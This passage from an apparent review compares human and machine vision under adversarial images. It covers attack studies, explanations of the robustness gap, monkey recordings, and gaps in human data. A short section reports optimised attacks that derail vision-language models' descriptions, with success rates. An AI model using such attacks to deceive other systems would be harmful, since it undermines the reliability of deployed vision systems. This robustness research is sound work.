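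That conclusion fits the older evidence on shape and texture, and with so many models tested, a few poor ones are unlikely to have produced the difference. The crossword answers are harder to interpret, because "crossword puzzle" and "chain mail" are both ImageNet classes, while "a cat filled with crosses" is not. Silhouettes avoid this problem because they contain no competing texture. The news report gives no accuracies and does not say whether the models included current chat systems.

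### Vision-language models under attack

None of those three studies altered its pictures by optimising against a particular model. Current open models remain easy to disrupt when researchers do optimise against them. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked four models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-VL, Granite-Vision, FastVLM and Phi-3.5-Vision. With a perturbation budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, the attack changed a model's description of the picture in 93.0% to 99.8% of cases.

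Making a model describe one particular other picture was much harder. At the same budget, attacks succeeded on 2% of pictures with Phi-3.5-Vision, 9% with Qwen2.5-VL, 26% with FastVLM and 41% with Granite-Vision. The attackers had paired the pictures at random, so most targets were unrelated to the originals. Attacks can thus easily stop these models from describing a picture correctly, but can't always make them describe the one the attacker chose. Success rates vary so much between models that it can be misleading to treat vision-language models as a single group.

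Another language model judged whether two descriptions meant the same thing, so these figures include any mistakes it made. No people took part, which is a more serious problem for comparing the models with people. Zini and colleagues call the changes imperceptible, but Redgrave and Czajka's participants noticed most attacks even at 8/255. People would probably still describe most of these pictures correctly, judging by the experiments of Veerabadran and colleagues, but those experiments used different attacks and photographs.

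Bartoldson and colleagues came closest to directly comparing people with a chat model on adversarial images. GPT-4 correctly identified fewer of the altered photographs than people did, but the attack targeted a different network. An attack on GPT-4 itself might have lowered its score much further.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the four models in the 2026 attack are small by current standards. None of the experiments described here gave the same attacked images to people and to the leading multimodal models of 2026. Those models differ from the tested ones in size and training data, and often in their ability to examine a picture in several steps. Any of these differences could change the result. Neither the older failures nor better scores on ordinary benchmarks are evidence of whether the newer models have the same weaknesses.

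## Why does the gap persist?

Neither adversarial training nor larger training sets have produced a model that succeeds and fails on the same images as people. Researchers have offered several explanations, but each accounts for only part of the evidence, and more than one could be true.

### Predictive patterns that people do not use

Training rewards a classifier for using anything in a picture that helps predict the label, whether or not a person could see it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that photographs contain many faint patterns of this kind, and that attacks work by changing them.

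They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is also robust if it remains useful after an attacker has made the worst change δ that the budget allows:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is useful and non-robust. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a faint pattern in the fur averages +0.01 in photographs of cats and −0.01 in photographs of dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.005, and that a measure of ear shape averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The pattern identifies the animal about 98% of the time and ear shape about 89%, so ordinary training favours the pattern. If an attacker can shift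 either number by 4/255, the pattern's accuracy falls to about 13%, while the accuracy of ear shape stays at about 89%.

To test whether real photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost nothing else predicted the labels. They altered each CIFAR-10 photograph slightly until an ordinary network gave it a different label, then relabelled it to match. A picture that people see as a dog might now be labelled a cat. They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

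The new network classified 63.3% of the clean photographs correctly when the false labels were chosen at random. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original photographs gave 95.3%. In a stricter version, each class always received the same false label, so every dog might be labelled "cat". A network trained this way scored 43.7%, whereas one that learned from what people can see would label the dogs in the test "cat" and score close to zero. On a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with the stricter version, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

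The stricter version, which uses fixed labels, is the better evidence. When labels are random, the perturbations may add a little visible evidence for the new class, and a network can get a small part of its accuracy from it. Any such help in the fixed-label version would have to outweigh all the visible evidence for the wrong answer.

The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse, keeping only the features that a robust model uses. For each original image, they started from an unrelated photograph and changed it until the robust model's late-stage activity matched its activity for the original image, much as other researchers make metamers. Networks trained on these pictures were fairly robust, even though they saw no attacks during training. Networks trained on pictures made with an ordinary model had almost no robustness.

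This account also explains transfer, where an attack made for one network fools another. Networks that learn from similar photographs should pick up similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the pictures with fixed false labels. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by attacks on the original network.

However, Nakkiran made adversarial images that did not fool other networks and from which a new network could learn nothing useful about clean photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such images adversarial bugs, meaning that they exploit blind spots in one network's weights that match no pattern in the data.

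The experiment also involved no human participants. It is strong evidence that faint patterns predict labels, but it doesn't explain why human vision makes so little use of them. If these patterns were the whole difference between people and networks, a network that had learned to ignore them should classify pictures as people do. Robust models are the closest to such a network, but they still classify pictures differently from people.

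### Stability only near photographs

Adversarial training only discourages a network from using patterns that an attacker can reverse within a fixed limit on changes to the image. Golan and colleagues describe stability within a fixed distance as a stand-in for the real standard, which is usually human judgment. The stand-in works if each category occupies a compact region whose boundaries lie far from the training images, but they point out that this is not true in general.

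Adversarial training also protects models only within a limited distance of the training images, and almost every possible image lies beyond it. The best test of models at those distances is controversial stimuli, which are images built to make models disagree. On the ones Reznik and colleagues built for robust models, the models predicted people's choices about as well as a coin toss.

Adversarial training can also fail within its budget, the largest image change it covers, because a small change sometimes does alter what a picture shows. Golan and colleagues cite "invariance attacks", in which a person edits an image by hand until it belongs to a different class while staying within the budget. Adversarial training teaches the network to keep the old label, which is now wrong. A larger budget protects more pictures but also includes more of these cases. This may be one reason the model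 trained at a budget of 10 changed people's answers less efficiently than the one trained at 3 in the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues.

Distance from the training images does not explain why robust models share some features with people even in images that began as random noise. It also does not explain why people largely agreed with one another about the odd pictures in the controversial set, since they had no special training on them either.

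### Learning labels without learning how things look

An ordinary classifier learns only p(y | x), the probability of a label given a picture. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), how probable a picture is if it shows a given class, and then works backwards with Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / Σ p(x | y′) p(y′)

The sum is over all classes y′. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains why a generative classifier might help. An ordinary classifier can reduce its loss by using a few features that happen to accompany the label, such as the grass behind a cow. A generative model has to account for the whole image, so it must learn about the cow as well.

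Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, turned three text-to-image models into classifiers. One type, a diffusion model, makes pictures by removing noise. To classify a picture with a diffusion model, the method adds noise to the picture and has the model reconstruct it once for each class, using a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog". The class with the most accurate reconstruction is the answer. This is slow because 1,000 classes require at least 1,000 reconstructions per picture.

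On pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, the model Imagen chose the shape 99% of the time, Stable Diffusion 93% and Parti 92%. People averaged 96%, with individuals ranging from 92% to 99%. Jaini and colleagues also report that generative classifiers approached human accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of picture, made errors more like people's than earlier models did, and responded to some visual illusions.

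These results are impressive, but none of them involves attacked images. The shape score counts only answers that name one of the two objects, so a model can score 99% and still often name neither. The models had also trained on very large sets of captioned pictures, so comparing them with classifiers trained on ImageNet does not isolate the effect of the generative method. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) cautions that the humanlike traits found in diffusion models may not extend to other generative classifiers. Parti is not a diffusion model but also shows the preference for shape, so at least that trait seems to extend further.

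Golan and colleagues ran the best test so far on optimised images. Generative and partly generative models led, but still fell short of the human noise ceiling. Success also depended heavily on the task. A simple generative model that did well on digits came last of seven on small colour photographs.

One possible reason for the gap is that generative models often give a high probability to a picture whose low-level statistics are close to the training average, even when its content is very different from the training images. Such a model has learned much more about pixels than about objects. A more direct test would be to attack a text-to-image classifier itself and ask people to label the same pictures.

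### Texture and overall shape

Researchers once thought that networks recognised objects much as people do. Kriegeskorte (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks*, wrote that a network "acquires complex knowledge about the kinds of shapes associated with each category". He relied partly on pictures of what activates individual units, but warned that the units shown in published examples had been chosen because they were easy to interpret.

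Wichmann and Geirhos review the evidence against that view. When people see an image with a cat's shape and an elephant's skin, they almost always answer "cat". ImageNet-trained networks labelled such images by texture 57.1% to 82.8% of the time, depending on their design. BagNet, a network that processes small patches separately and cannot represent overall shape, still labelled photographs about as accurately as several standard networks, so accurate labelling evidently does not require shape. The 2026 study of silhouettes and filled outlines also concluded that models depend mainly on surface patterns.

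This would help explain small-perturbation attacks, because slight changes to many pixels can change a fine texture but can't move the outline of a banana. It may also help explain why people ignore patterns that networks use. Wichmann and Geirhos describe an experiment by Malhotra and colleagues in which people learning to classify new objects kept using shape even though texture was the better guide, while networks did not. People seem to bring a preference for shape to the task, and ordinary training does nothing to produce one in a network.

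A preference for shape is not enough to close the gap. Adversarially trained networks strongly prefer shape but still fail on controversial stimuli, and instilling the preference by training networks on images with altered textures did not make their metamers easier for people to recognise.

Failures on unusual camera angles are also hard to explain this way. One group searched for views of objects that eight networks would misclassify. The networks were 70% to 80% accurate on standard photographs, but on these views most scored below 20% and the best scored below 50%. Wichmann and Geirhos found the published examples easy to recognise. An odd angle changes which surfaces of a school bus are visible, but the paint is still yellow, so a network that simply recognised textures shouldn't fail so badly. These networks apparently lack people's knowledge of what a solid object looks like from different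 sides.

### Several resolutions, time and feedback

A classifier usually receives one fixed grid of pixels. People's eyes move several times a second, so the brain receives a series of views, each sharp in a different place. A perturbation that works in one view may not work in the next. The brain can also use its first impression to re-examine the details.

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan built part of this process into a defence called a multi-resolution self-ensemble. The network receives several copies of the picture at once, at different resolutions, with small random shifts and added noise. The defence also combines predictions from many of the network's layers. When an attack makes a dog look like a car to the final layer, the middle layers still respond mostly as they would to a dog, so the attacker has to fool many layers together. They claimed that this matched or exceeded the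 best robustness then known, without adversarial training and with 100 to 1,000 times less computing.

Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr soon reported an attack that reduced the defence's accuracy almost to zero. They argued in their title that the defence suffered from gradient masking, in which a defence hides the gradients an attacker needs without making the network's answers more stable.

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found a mistake in the attack. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds and limited the change in each round to 8/255, but after the first round it measured that limit from the previous round's output instead of the original photograph. The total change reached about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four, and it could rise to 160/255. Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged the error.

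With the budget enforced, Fort measured a "preliminary" robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. That is well above zero, but the attack still succeeded on up to four in five pictures. Fort also used a stronger version of the defence, with predictions from all 54 layers of a ResNet-152, whereas Zhang and colleagues had attacked a simpler demonstration model, so the two results don't show how much of the difference comes from correcting the attack. Accuracy under one attack is also only an upper limit, since a better attack might lower it.

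Some of the successful attacks also fooled people. One changed the model's answer from "house" to "road", and another changed it from "sea" to "mountain". Fort showed both pictures to a lecture audience in November 2024 with a limited list of classes, and most people chose the same wrong answers as the model. If such cases are common, the defence may have made the model more humanlike, even though these cases count as failures on the benchmark.

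Two pictures are very little evidence of that. Fort says such cases were "not infrequent" but gives no rate, and chose these two as examples. The audience picked from a short list of labels, and Fort does not report how people labelled the clean versions, which matters because the photographs are only 32 pixels wide. The result agrees with what Bartoldson and colleagues found for deceptive images, but a proper test would need randomly chosen attacks and clean images as a control.

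The evidence for feedback is also limited. Wichmann and Geirhos point out that a deep enough network without feedback can compute anything that a network with feedback can compute in a limited time, because each pass around the loop can become an extra set of layers. Feedback may still make a solution more efficient or easier to learn. One of the seven colour-photograph models that Golan and colleagues tested had feedback connections, but it predicted people's responses less well than the adversarially trained models and no better than ordinary classifiers. One network from that period is not enough evidence to tell whether feedback helps.

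### Is the comparison unfair?

All of these explanations assume that people really are harder to fool than networks. But most attacks rely on the target network's weights, and Elsayed and colleagues note that nobody has similar access to the brain. Wichmann and Geirhos add that human answers vary between viewings and depend on what the person has just seen.

Kriegeskorte's suggestion that individual people have their own hidden weaknesses is hard to test, because a picture that one person misreads might look normal to everybody else, and nobody has been able to optimise an image for one particular brain.

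*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) replies to the related argument that visual illusions show people are vulnerable too. It notes that illusions take skill and effort to create, whereas a single gradient step produces adversarial images for many photographs. This is a weak reply to Kriegeskorte's suggestion, since the people who design illusions have no gradients to follow. Wichmann and Geirhos make the better point that known illusions depend on very particular pictures, while an attacker can make a standard network misclassify almost any photograph.

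The objection also can't explain every difference. Small perturbations swayed a network that nobody had attacked far more than they swayed people, and robust models that weren't used to make the controversial stimuli still matched people's responses less often than other people did. People therefore do not share many of the networks' weaknesses, though they may have others.

Wichmann and Geirhos's "crocodile conjecture" holds that no change of at most 0.01 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, can make a person see a photograph of bananas as a crocodile. To refute it, someone would have to show a person such an altered photograph at the centre of their gaze for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds, and the person would have to choose "crocodile" over "banana". Wichmann and Geirhos acknowledge that, strictly speaking, no one knows whether the conjecture is true.

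Golan and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison. Researchers usually treat one trained network as the model and compare it with the average person. They could instead train many copies from different starting points and treat each as an individual. A copy's quirks would then count against the model only if they differed in kind or amount from those of individual people.

### Sensitive neurons and stable answers

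One experiment has come close to an adversarial attack on an individual brain. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex. They could not compute the neurons' gradients, so they built a substitute model and improved it day by day.

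The substitute was an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with added weights that predicted the firing at each site. The researchers attacked the substitute to find small image changes that should raise or lower a site's firing, then showed the monkey the clean and attacked pictures for 100 milliseconds each. They retrained the substitute on the recorded responses and attacked it again the next day. Over six days, the training data grew to about 100,000 samples. The effect of the smallest image changes grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth.

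Guo and colleagues compared neurons with network units by dividing the change in each one's response by its normal variation across clean photographs. Units near the end of an ordinary ResNet-50 shifted by more than ten times their normal variation. The monkey's neural sites were about ten times less sensitive, and units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the monkey's sites. The monkey figures are minimum estimates of sensitivity, because those attacks relied on an imperfect substitute for the neurons, whereas the attacks on the networks used their exact gradients.

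The changes were very small. Their sizes are on the same scale as the budgets of Gaziv and colleagues, where turning one pixel from black to white counts as 1.73. At size 1, people who saw the two versions one after the other correctly judged whether they were identical only 51% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. At an average size of 4, an altered picture from a site's least preferred category made the site fire more than pictures from its preferred category normally did. At size 10, firing reached 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the preferred category, and the altered pictures usually did not look like that category.

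A change of 0.01 to every value in a 224 × 224 colour picture has a size of about 3.9. Wichmann and Geirhos believe nobody could mistake a banana for a crocodile when changes are limited to this size, but it is almost exactly the limit at which these sites, on average, lost their preference between categories. Guo and colleagues call this an apparent paradox, because object recognition depends on these neurons but seems far more stable than they are.

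They suggest two possible answers. Primate vision may not be robust, and experiments may not yet have found the perturbations that fool it. Alternatively, the brain may correct the errors, either across the whole population of neurons or in a later area that identifies the object from their activity.

The correction may not require any special mechanism. Each attack targeted one site. If a decision depends on the average of 100 sites and an attack shifts one of them by three standard deviations, the average moves by only 0.03 standard deviations. Real perturbations would also disturb neighbouring sites, but their effects might partly cancel. An attack on a network's label can instead push thousands of units slightly in whichever direction harms the final answer. These recordings do not show what a comparable attack on the monkey's decision would do.

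Noise in the brain could also help people resist adversarial images. According to *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021), adding neuron-like randomness to a network's responses makes it less vulnerable to attack. The responses to a clean picture and its attacked version then overlap, so the attack changes the answer less reliably. But the randomness reduces accuracy somewhat on clean pictures. The study concerned networks, so it shows only that brains could benefit in this way.

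Guo and colleagues propose running their procedure on behaviour. Experimenters would fit a network to one person's answers, attack the network, show that person the resulting pictures, and refit the network to the new answers. If the person's errors increased from round to round at a small perturbation budget, that would confirm the hidden weaknesses. If they didn't, the method might be too weak, so the experimenters would also need to run it on a network, using only that network's answers. Failure with the person would be evidence against those weaknesses if the same number of answers was enough to break the network. At one answer every two seconds, 100,000 answers would take a person about 56 hours, and each answer would contain much less information than the firing of 21 sites.

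Experiments with a monkey trained to report what it sees could help distinguish the possible explanations. Researchers would train a program to read the object's identity from all the recorded sites, then search for small image perturbations that change the program's answer. If the monkey made the same errors, its vision would be less robust than it seems. If the program failed but the monkey did not, the recorded sites would not fully explain the monkey's robustness, and other neurons or a later brain area would probably be correcting the errors. If even a strong attack could not change the program's answer, the population as a whole would be stable even though its individual sites are not.

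## What human data exist, and what is missing?

Testing these explanations requires people's answers to the same images given to the models, and few such answers exist. A typical experiment shows people one family of adversarial images, at one or a few strengths, with one task. Many experiments also collect only a few answers per image, which is enough to estimate people's average error rate but not to tell which images they get wrong.

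### The early user studies

Zhou and Firestone noted that researchers often claimed that people could not recognise adversarial images but seldom tested the claim. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) reported an early test of how people read altered images. The attack finds the pixels that most strongly push a network towards a chosen digit and turns them fully white. It succeeded in 97.1% of attempts on LeNet, an early digit classifier, and successful attacks changed 32 of the image's 784 pixels on average. The researchers then used Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to ask people whether each image showed a digit and, if so, which one.

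People correctly named 95.3% of the unaltered digits, about 90% of those in which the attack changed less than 14.29% of the pixels, and 71% of those in which it changed more. These results support the claim that people can usually still read an altered digit. They don't support the paper's broader conclusion that "humans cannot perceive the perturbation", because nobody asked the participants whether the images looked altered.

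The number of participants is unclear. The paper reports 349 people, but its three groups (74, 184 and 203) total 461, perhaps because some people joined more than one group. The 74 people in the first group each saw three images from a set of 222, which gives an average of one answer per image. That is too few to tell a digit that everybody misreads from one that a single careless participant misread.

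*Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people notice an attack. It compared a standard attack with one that changes only the busy parts of a photograph, where the grey values around a pixel vary a lot. Both attacks continued until the network Inception v3 was 99% confident of the wrong label. Thirty-five people saw 240 pairs of pictures for five seconds each and judged whether the two pictures were identical. Each of 80 photographs appeared once beside an identical copy and once beside each of its two attacked versions.

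People called the standard pairs identical less than half the time and the hidden pairs more than half the time. They called truly identical pairs identical significantly more often than the hidden pairs, so at least some participants evidently noticed some of the hidden attacks. Göpfert and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that people do not perceive the hidden attacks as different from the originals.

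People are more likely to notice an attack when they can compare the image with the original. *Hide and Seek* (2022) therefore distinguishes between human inspectors who know the whole set of original images, those who can look at a few untouched examples, and those who have little or nothing to compare. One of its questionnaires showed three untouched pictures for reference and then 20 others to judge. The pairs that Göpfert and colleagues used put viewers in a position similar to that of the best-informed inspector. Few people who come across an attacked image are in that position.

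### An inventory

The table lists the main experiments on adversarial images, then four on related images not optimised against a particular model. The largest of those four, *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior* (Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues, 2018), used ordinary computer-rendered objects and shows how much human data researchers can collect.

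| Study | Images | Scale | Task | Models attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues, 2015 | Altered digits | 349 people; apparently about one judgment per image | Is it a digit, and which? | LeNet |
| Elsayed and colleagues, 2018 | Small perturbations, 32 and 40/255 | 38 people; 140 to 950 trials each | Two classes, 63 or 71 ms | Ten ImageNet networks |
| Zhou and Firestone, 2019 | Fooling images and four other sets | 1,595 people; roughly 160 to 200 judgments for each of 48 evolved images | Choose a label or an image | AlexNet and others |
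| Han and colleagues, 2019 | Small perturbations, 48/255 | 14 people; 48 pictures in four versions | Animate or inanimate, 300 ms | VGG19 |
| Golan and colleagues, 2019 | Controversial digits and small photographs | 30 people for digits, 60 for photographs; 30 judgments per image | Rate every label | Nine digit models, seven photograph models |
| Göpfert and colleagues, 2020 | Attacked photographs | 35 people; 35 judgments per pair | Identical or different, 5 s | Inception v3 |
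| Dujmović and colleagues, 2020 | Fooling images | 100 to 200 people per experiment; about as many judgments per image | Choose a label or an image | AlexNet, ResNet-18 and others |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, 2023 | Small perturbations, 2 to 16/255 | Almost 400 people per experiment; about 24 judgments per picture | Which looks more like a cat? | Six ImageNet networks |
| Gaziv and colleagues, 2023 | Larger changes made with robust models | 119 people | Nine categories, 100 to 800 ms | Versions of ResNet-50 |
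| Feather and colleagues, 2023 | Model metamers | About 20 people per experiment | Sixteen categories | Ordinary and robust networks |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | Small perturbations, 8/255 | Three people; three judgments for each of 2,629 images | Ten classes and confidence | One robust model |
| Redgrave and Czajka, 2025 | Small perturbations, 1 to 8/255 | 330 people; 50 images each | Altered or not? | ResNet50, DenseNet121 |
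| Reznik and colleagues, 2026 | Controversial stimuli | 60 people; ten judgments for each of 1,008 images | Two categories and confidence | Four robust models |
| Borji, 2026 | Label-keeping large perturbations | Five people; 106 judgments | Ten classes or "Cannot tell" | ResNet-18 |
| Rajalingham and colleagues, 2018 | Ordinary rendered objects | 1,472 people; 271 or 1,424 judgments per image on average | Two objects, 100 ms | None |
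| Geirhos and colleagues, 2021 | Distortions | 90 people; 85,120 judgments | Sixteen categories, 200 ms | None |
| Zimmerli and colleagues, 2025 | Coloured masks | Six people; 25 pictures at each of four strengths | Ten categories | None directly |
| Basoc and colleagues, 2026 | Striped colours | 61 students | Choose an animal, 3 s | None |

To test a new model on any of these images, researchers need the images and each participant's answer to each one. Published averages are not enough, because error consistency compares two observers image by image. Geirhos (2022) says in *Do machines see like humans?* that the distorted photographs and people's decisions about them are public in the "model-vs-human" toolkit. Xu and colleagues used data from this collection to compare 31 models.

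For images made by attacking a model, it is harder to confirm that the human data are public. Borji's study kit lets others collect more responses. The paper by Göpfert and colleagues does not mention a release of its images or responses. Anyone who wants to pool data from the other experiments would have to check each repository for both the images and the individual responses.

### Combinations that remain untested

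These experiments differ in kind of image, strength, viewing time and task. A dash in the next table means that none of them tested that combination.

| Image family | Range of strengths | Brief viewing | Unlimited viewing | Option to reject every label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small perturbations | 1 to 48/255, but not within one task | Yes | Yes | – |
| Fooling images | No original to measure from | – | Yes | – |
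| Label-keeping large perturbations | Six distances | – | Yes, five people | Yes, five people |
| Controversial stimuli | No original to measure from | – | Yes | Digits and small photographs only |
| Larger changes made with robust models | Several budgets | Yes | – | – |

Experiments on small perturbations cover a wide range of strengths, but they measured different things. Researchers tested whether people notice an attack at strengths from 1/255 to 8/255, and whether an attack biases their choice between two versions of an image at strengths from 2/255 to 16/255. The main test of whether people misclassify full-sized photographs used a strength of 32/255 and showed each image for less than a tenth of a second. Nobody can join these results into one curve, because differences between them could come from the strength of the attack, the question people were asked or the viewing time.

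Brief-viewing data on fooling images are also missing, and they could show whether the disagreement between people and the network arises early or late in human vision. Someone might see a bagel in the golden blob for an instant and then reject it after a closer look. If so, people would agree with the network more at a glance than with unlimited time, and the disagreement would arise in the later stages. If agreement were equally low at a glance, the disagreement would arise earlier.

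There are also few data on images that people misread and models get right. Wichmann and Geirhos describe a thought experiment with two sets of images. The first contains adversarial images and slightly unusual viewpoints, which people would classify almost as well as usual, while a network's accuracy could fall to zero. The second contains distorted images that people consistently misread but a network classifies very well. If both sets exist, people and the network cannot be recognising objects in similar ways.

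According to Geirhos, standard models recognised some distorted pictures that every participant missed. But most of the distortions were judged by only four people, and if half the population can read a picture, four people will all miss it about 6% of the time. For images optimised so that models recognise them and people don't, the only human data are Borji's 106 judgments.

None of these experiments tested one group of people on all the image families under the same protocol, and no other study is known to have done so. Zhou and Firestone tested the widest variety, with five image sets, but each experiment used different participants and the tasks differed. Their results therefore don't show which kind of image people interpret most like a network does.

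### How many judgments does an image need?

Suppose a share p of all people would call a picture a lion, and n of them judge it. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured share and the true one, is:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

It is largest when the picture splits people evenly:

| Judgments per image | Standard error, in percentage points | An experiment of about this size |
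|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 | Bartoldson and colleagues |
| 10 | 16 | Reznik and colleagues |
| 30 | 9 | Golan and colleagues |
| 100 | 5 | Dujmović and colleagues |
| 1,424 | 1.3 | Rajalingham and colleagues, main images |

If ten people split five to five, the true share could be anywhere from about 19% to 81% (95% confidence interval). With 100 people split evenly, the range shrinks to about 40% to 60%. Even if all ten people agree, the true share could be as low as 69%.

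Averages over many images are far more precise than estimates for a single image. Reznik and colleagues' 10,080 judgments are enough to show that robust models predict people's choices less well than other people do, but too few to estimate how the public would divide over a particular image.

Detecting small effects takes much more data. At a budget of 2/255, people in Veerabadran and colleagues' third experiment chose the predicted version 52% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a bias that small in a single pair of pictures, an experiment would need about 4,900 judgments of that pair. The experiments had about 24 per picture, so they could establish the bias across many pictures but not identify which pictures caused it.

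Too few judgments per picture also make good models look worse than they are, because chance adds variation to the measured recognition rates. Suppose the true rate averages 80% and varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Even if a model predicted every picture's true rate exactly, the correlation between its predictions and the measured rates would be about 0.57 with three judgments per picture, 0.79 with ten and 0.97 with 100.

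Rajalingham and colleagues correct for this by splitting the judgments at random into two halves and checking how well the halves agree:

corrected correlation = ρ(m, h) / √( ρ(m, m) · ρ(h, h) )

Here ρ(m, h) is the correlation between the model's scores and people's, ρ(h, h) is the correlation between the two halves of the human data, and ρ(m, m) is the same for the model. Suppose a model correlates 0.4 with people, the two human halves correlate 0.64, and the model always gives the same answer to the same picture, so ρ(m, m) is 1. The corrected figure is then 0.4 / √(0.64 × 1) = 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. The correction makes the overall score fairer, but it cannot recover how people read an individual picture.

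Their experiment shows what dense data can reveal. They rendered 24 objects, such as a zebra and a dog, at random positions, sizes and angles on unrelated backgrounds, making 100 images of each. Participants saw an image for 100 milliseconds, then chose which of two objects it contained. The 1,472 participants made 927,296 judgments, which the researchers concentrated on 240 of the 2,400 images.

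With results averaged by object, the best networks of the time behaved much like people, confusing the same pairs of objects. On individual images, no network matched people, and monkeys doing the same task came closer than any network did. The particular image, rather than the object it showed, accounted for 52% of the variation in how well people did across images, so averaging by object hides much of what a model has to explain.

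Even this experiment collected only about 62 judgments for each combination of image and alternative object, because the 1,424 judgments of each main image were spread across 23 alternatives. The analysis also pools all participants into one "archetypal" human, so it can't measure error consistency between pairs of people, which requires individuals who have judged the same images. Five further participants, who made about 53,000 judgments each, partly fill that gap.

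### Why there are so few data

One possible reason is that an adversarial attack becomes outdated along with the model it was made for. An image that fools AlexNet may do nothing to a newer network, so anyone measuring a new model's robust accuracy has to attack that model. People's answers remain useful, however. If people say that a picture shows a lion, any later model can be tested on it. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 models in this way, none of which had been used to make their images.

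Old images remain a biased sample, however, because they concentrate on the weaknesses of the models that produced them. Rajalingham and colleagues provide some evidence, from ordinary images, on how long such weaknesses last. They measured how each network's performance on each image differed from people's. Copies of the same network shared 79% of the explainable variation in these differences, and networks with different designs shared 70%. The figure fell to 57% when the researchers changed a network's training images. Human data collected to expose one network's weaknesses may therefore stay useful when designs change but become less useful when training data change.

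Human studies have also been slow to adopt new models. Wichmann and Geirhos counted 13 abstracts that mentioned AlexNet at a 2022 vision science conference and only five that mentioned transformers, although they considered AlexNet outdated for nearly a decade. The data therefore become outdated partly because researchers choose to attack models that are already old.

A better explanation is that robustness benchmarks do not need human answers. They use the original photograph's label as the correct answer, on the assumption that a small enough change preserves it, so a program can score a model automatically. Asking people instead would be expensive because each model gets its own attacked images. The CIFAR-10 ranking at 8/255 has 98 models and 10,000 test photographs, or up to 980,000 attacked images. Three judgments of each would come to 2.94 million, more than three times as many as Rajalingham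 and colleagues collected from their main group. Judging only a sample would be much cheaper, but nobody has a reason to collect those judgments for a benchmark that never compares its labels with people's answers. Bartoldson and colleagues found that some of the labels no longer fit the images after the attack.

The difficulty of controlling online experiments explains less. Elsayed and colleagues seated people at a fixed distance from the screen in a dim room and used a light sensor to confirm that exposure times were accurate to within four milliseconds. Researchers can't do this in hundreds of homes, where a screen or browser that rescales a picture may also blur away a faint perturbation. These problems could hide the effect of a 2/255 perturbation, but they can hardly prevent research on fooling images or large perturbations, which remain visible on any ordinary display.

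Online data also seem fairly reliable. Rajalingham and colleagues, who collected nearly a million judgments online, cite earlier work in which laboratory and online participants showed almost identical patterns of performance on objects. They caution that this may not hold for single images, where the position of a person's head and eyes could matter more. This is a reason to repeat some images in a laboratory.

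Perhaps the work falls between two fields, because computer scientists are rewarded for attacks and defences and psychologists for controlled experiments on people. The evidence is indirect. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* used three participants from the research group that ran the study, all of whom already knew the ten classes in the test, whereas a psychologist would normally recruit outsiders. But the experiments on small perturbations combined strong attacks with careful psychological controls, so it is possible to do both.

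There is no shared set of human answers to adversarial images, most likely because neither field has treated one as a result worth having. Cost alone is not a convincing explanation, since collecting 100 judgments for each of Reznik and colleagues' 1,008 images would take about 100,000 judgments, roughly a ninth of what Rajalingham and colleagues gathered by 2018.

### Would more data explain the errors?

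Some psychologists doubt that a large dataset of errors would reveal much about vision. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argue in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2022) that a model's score for predicting human errors does not show which image features cause it to predict well. They point out that a digital clock can perfectly predict the time on a mechanical clock, though the two work in completely different ways.

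Bowers and colleagues distinguish prediction-based experiments, which score a model over pictures that differ in many ways at once, from controlled experiments, which change one thing to test a hypothesis. Geirhos and colleagues compared photographs with line drawings and other versions to test what networks rely on. Brain-Score, the public benchmark, loses this control by averaging a model's results over all 17 sets, so the total no longer shows whether the model handles shape as people do.

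In their best demonstration, some of the same researchers added small patches of pixels to photographs. The position of each patch indicated the photograph's category, and they trained a network that could classify by patch alone. They compared the network with neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, using a score based on how differently each system responds to every pair of images. For some arrangements of the patches, this network scored as high as networks trained on ordinary photographs. A good score therefore did not mean that the network and the monkey used the same features. The experiment does not show that such a network could reproduce people's errors picture by picture, which would be a harder test.

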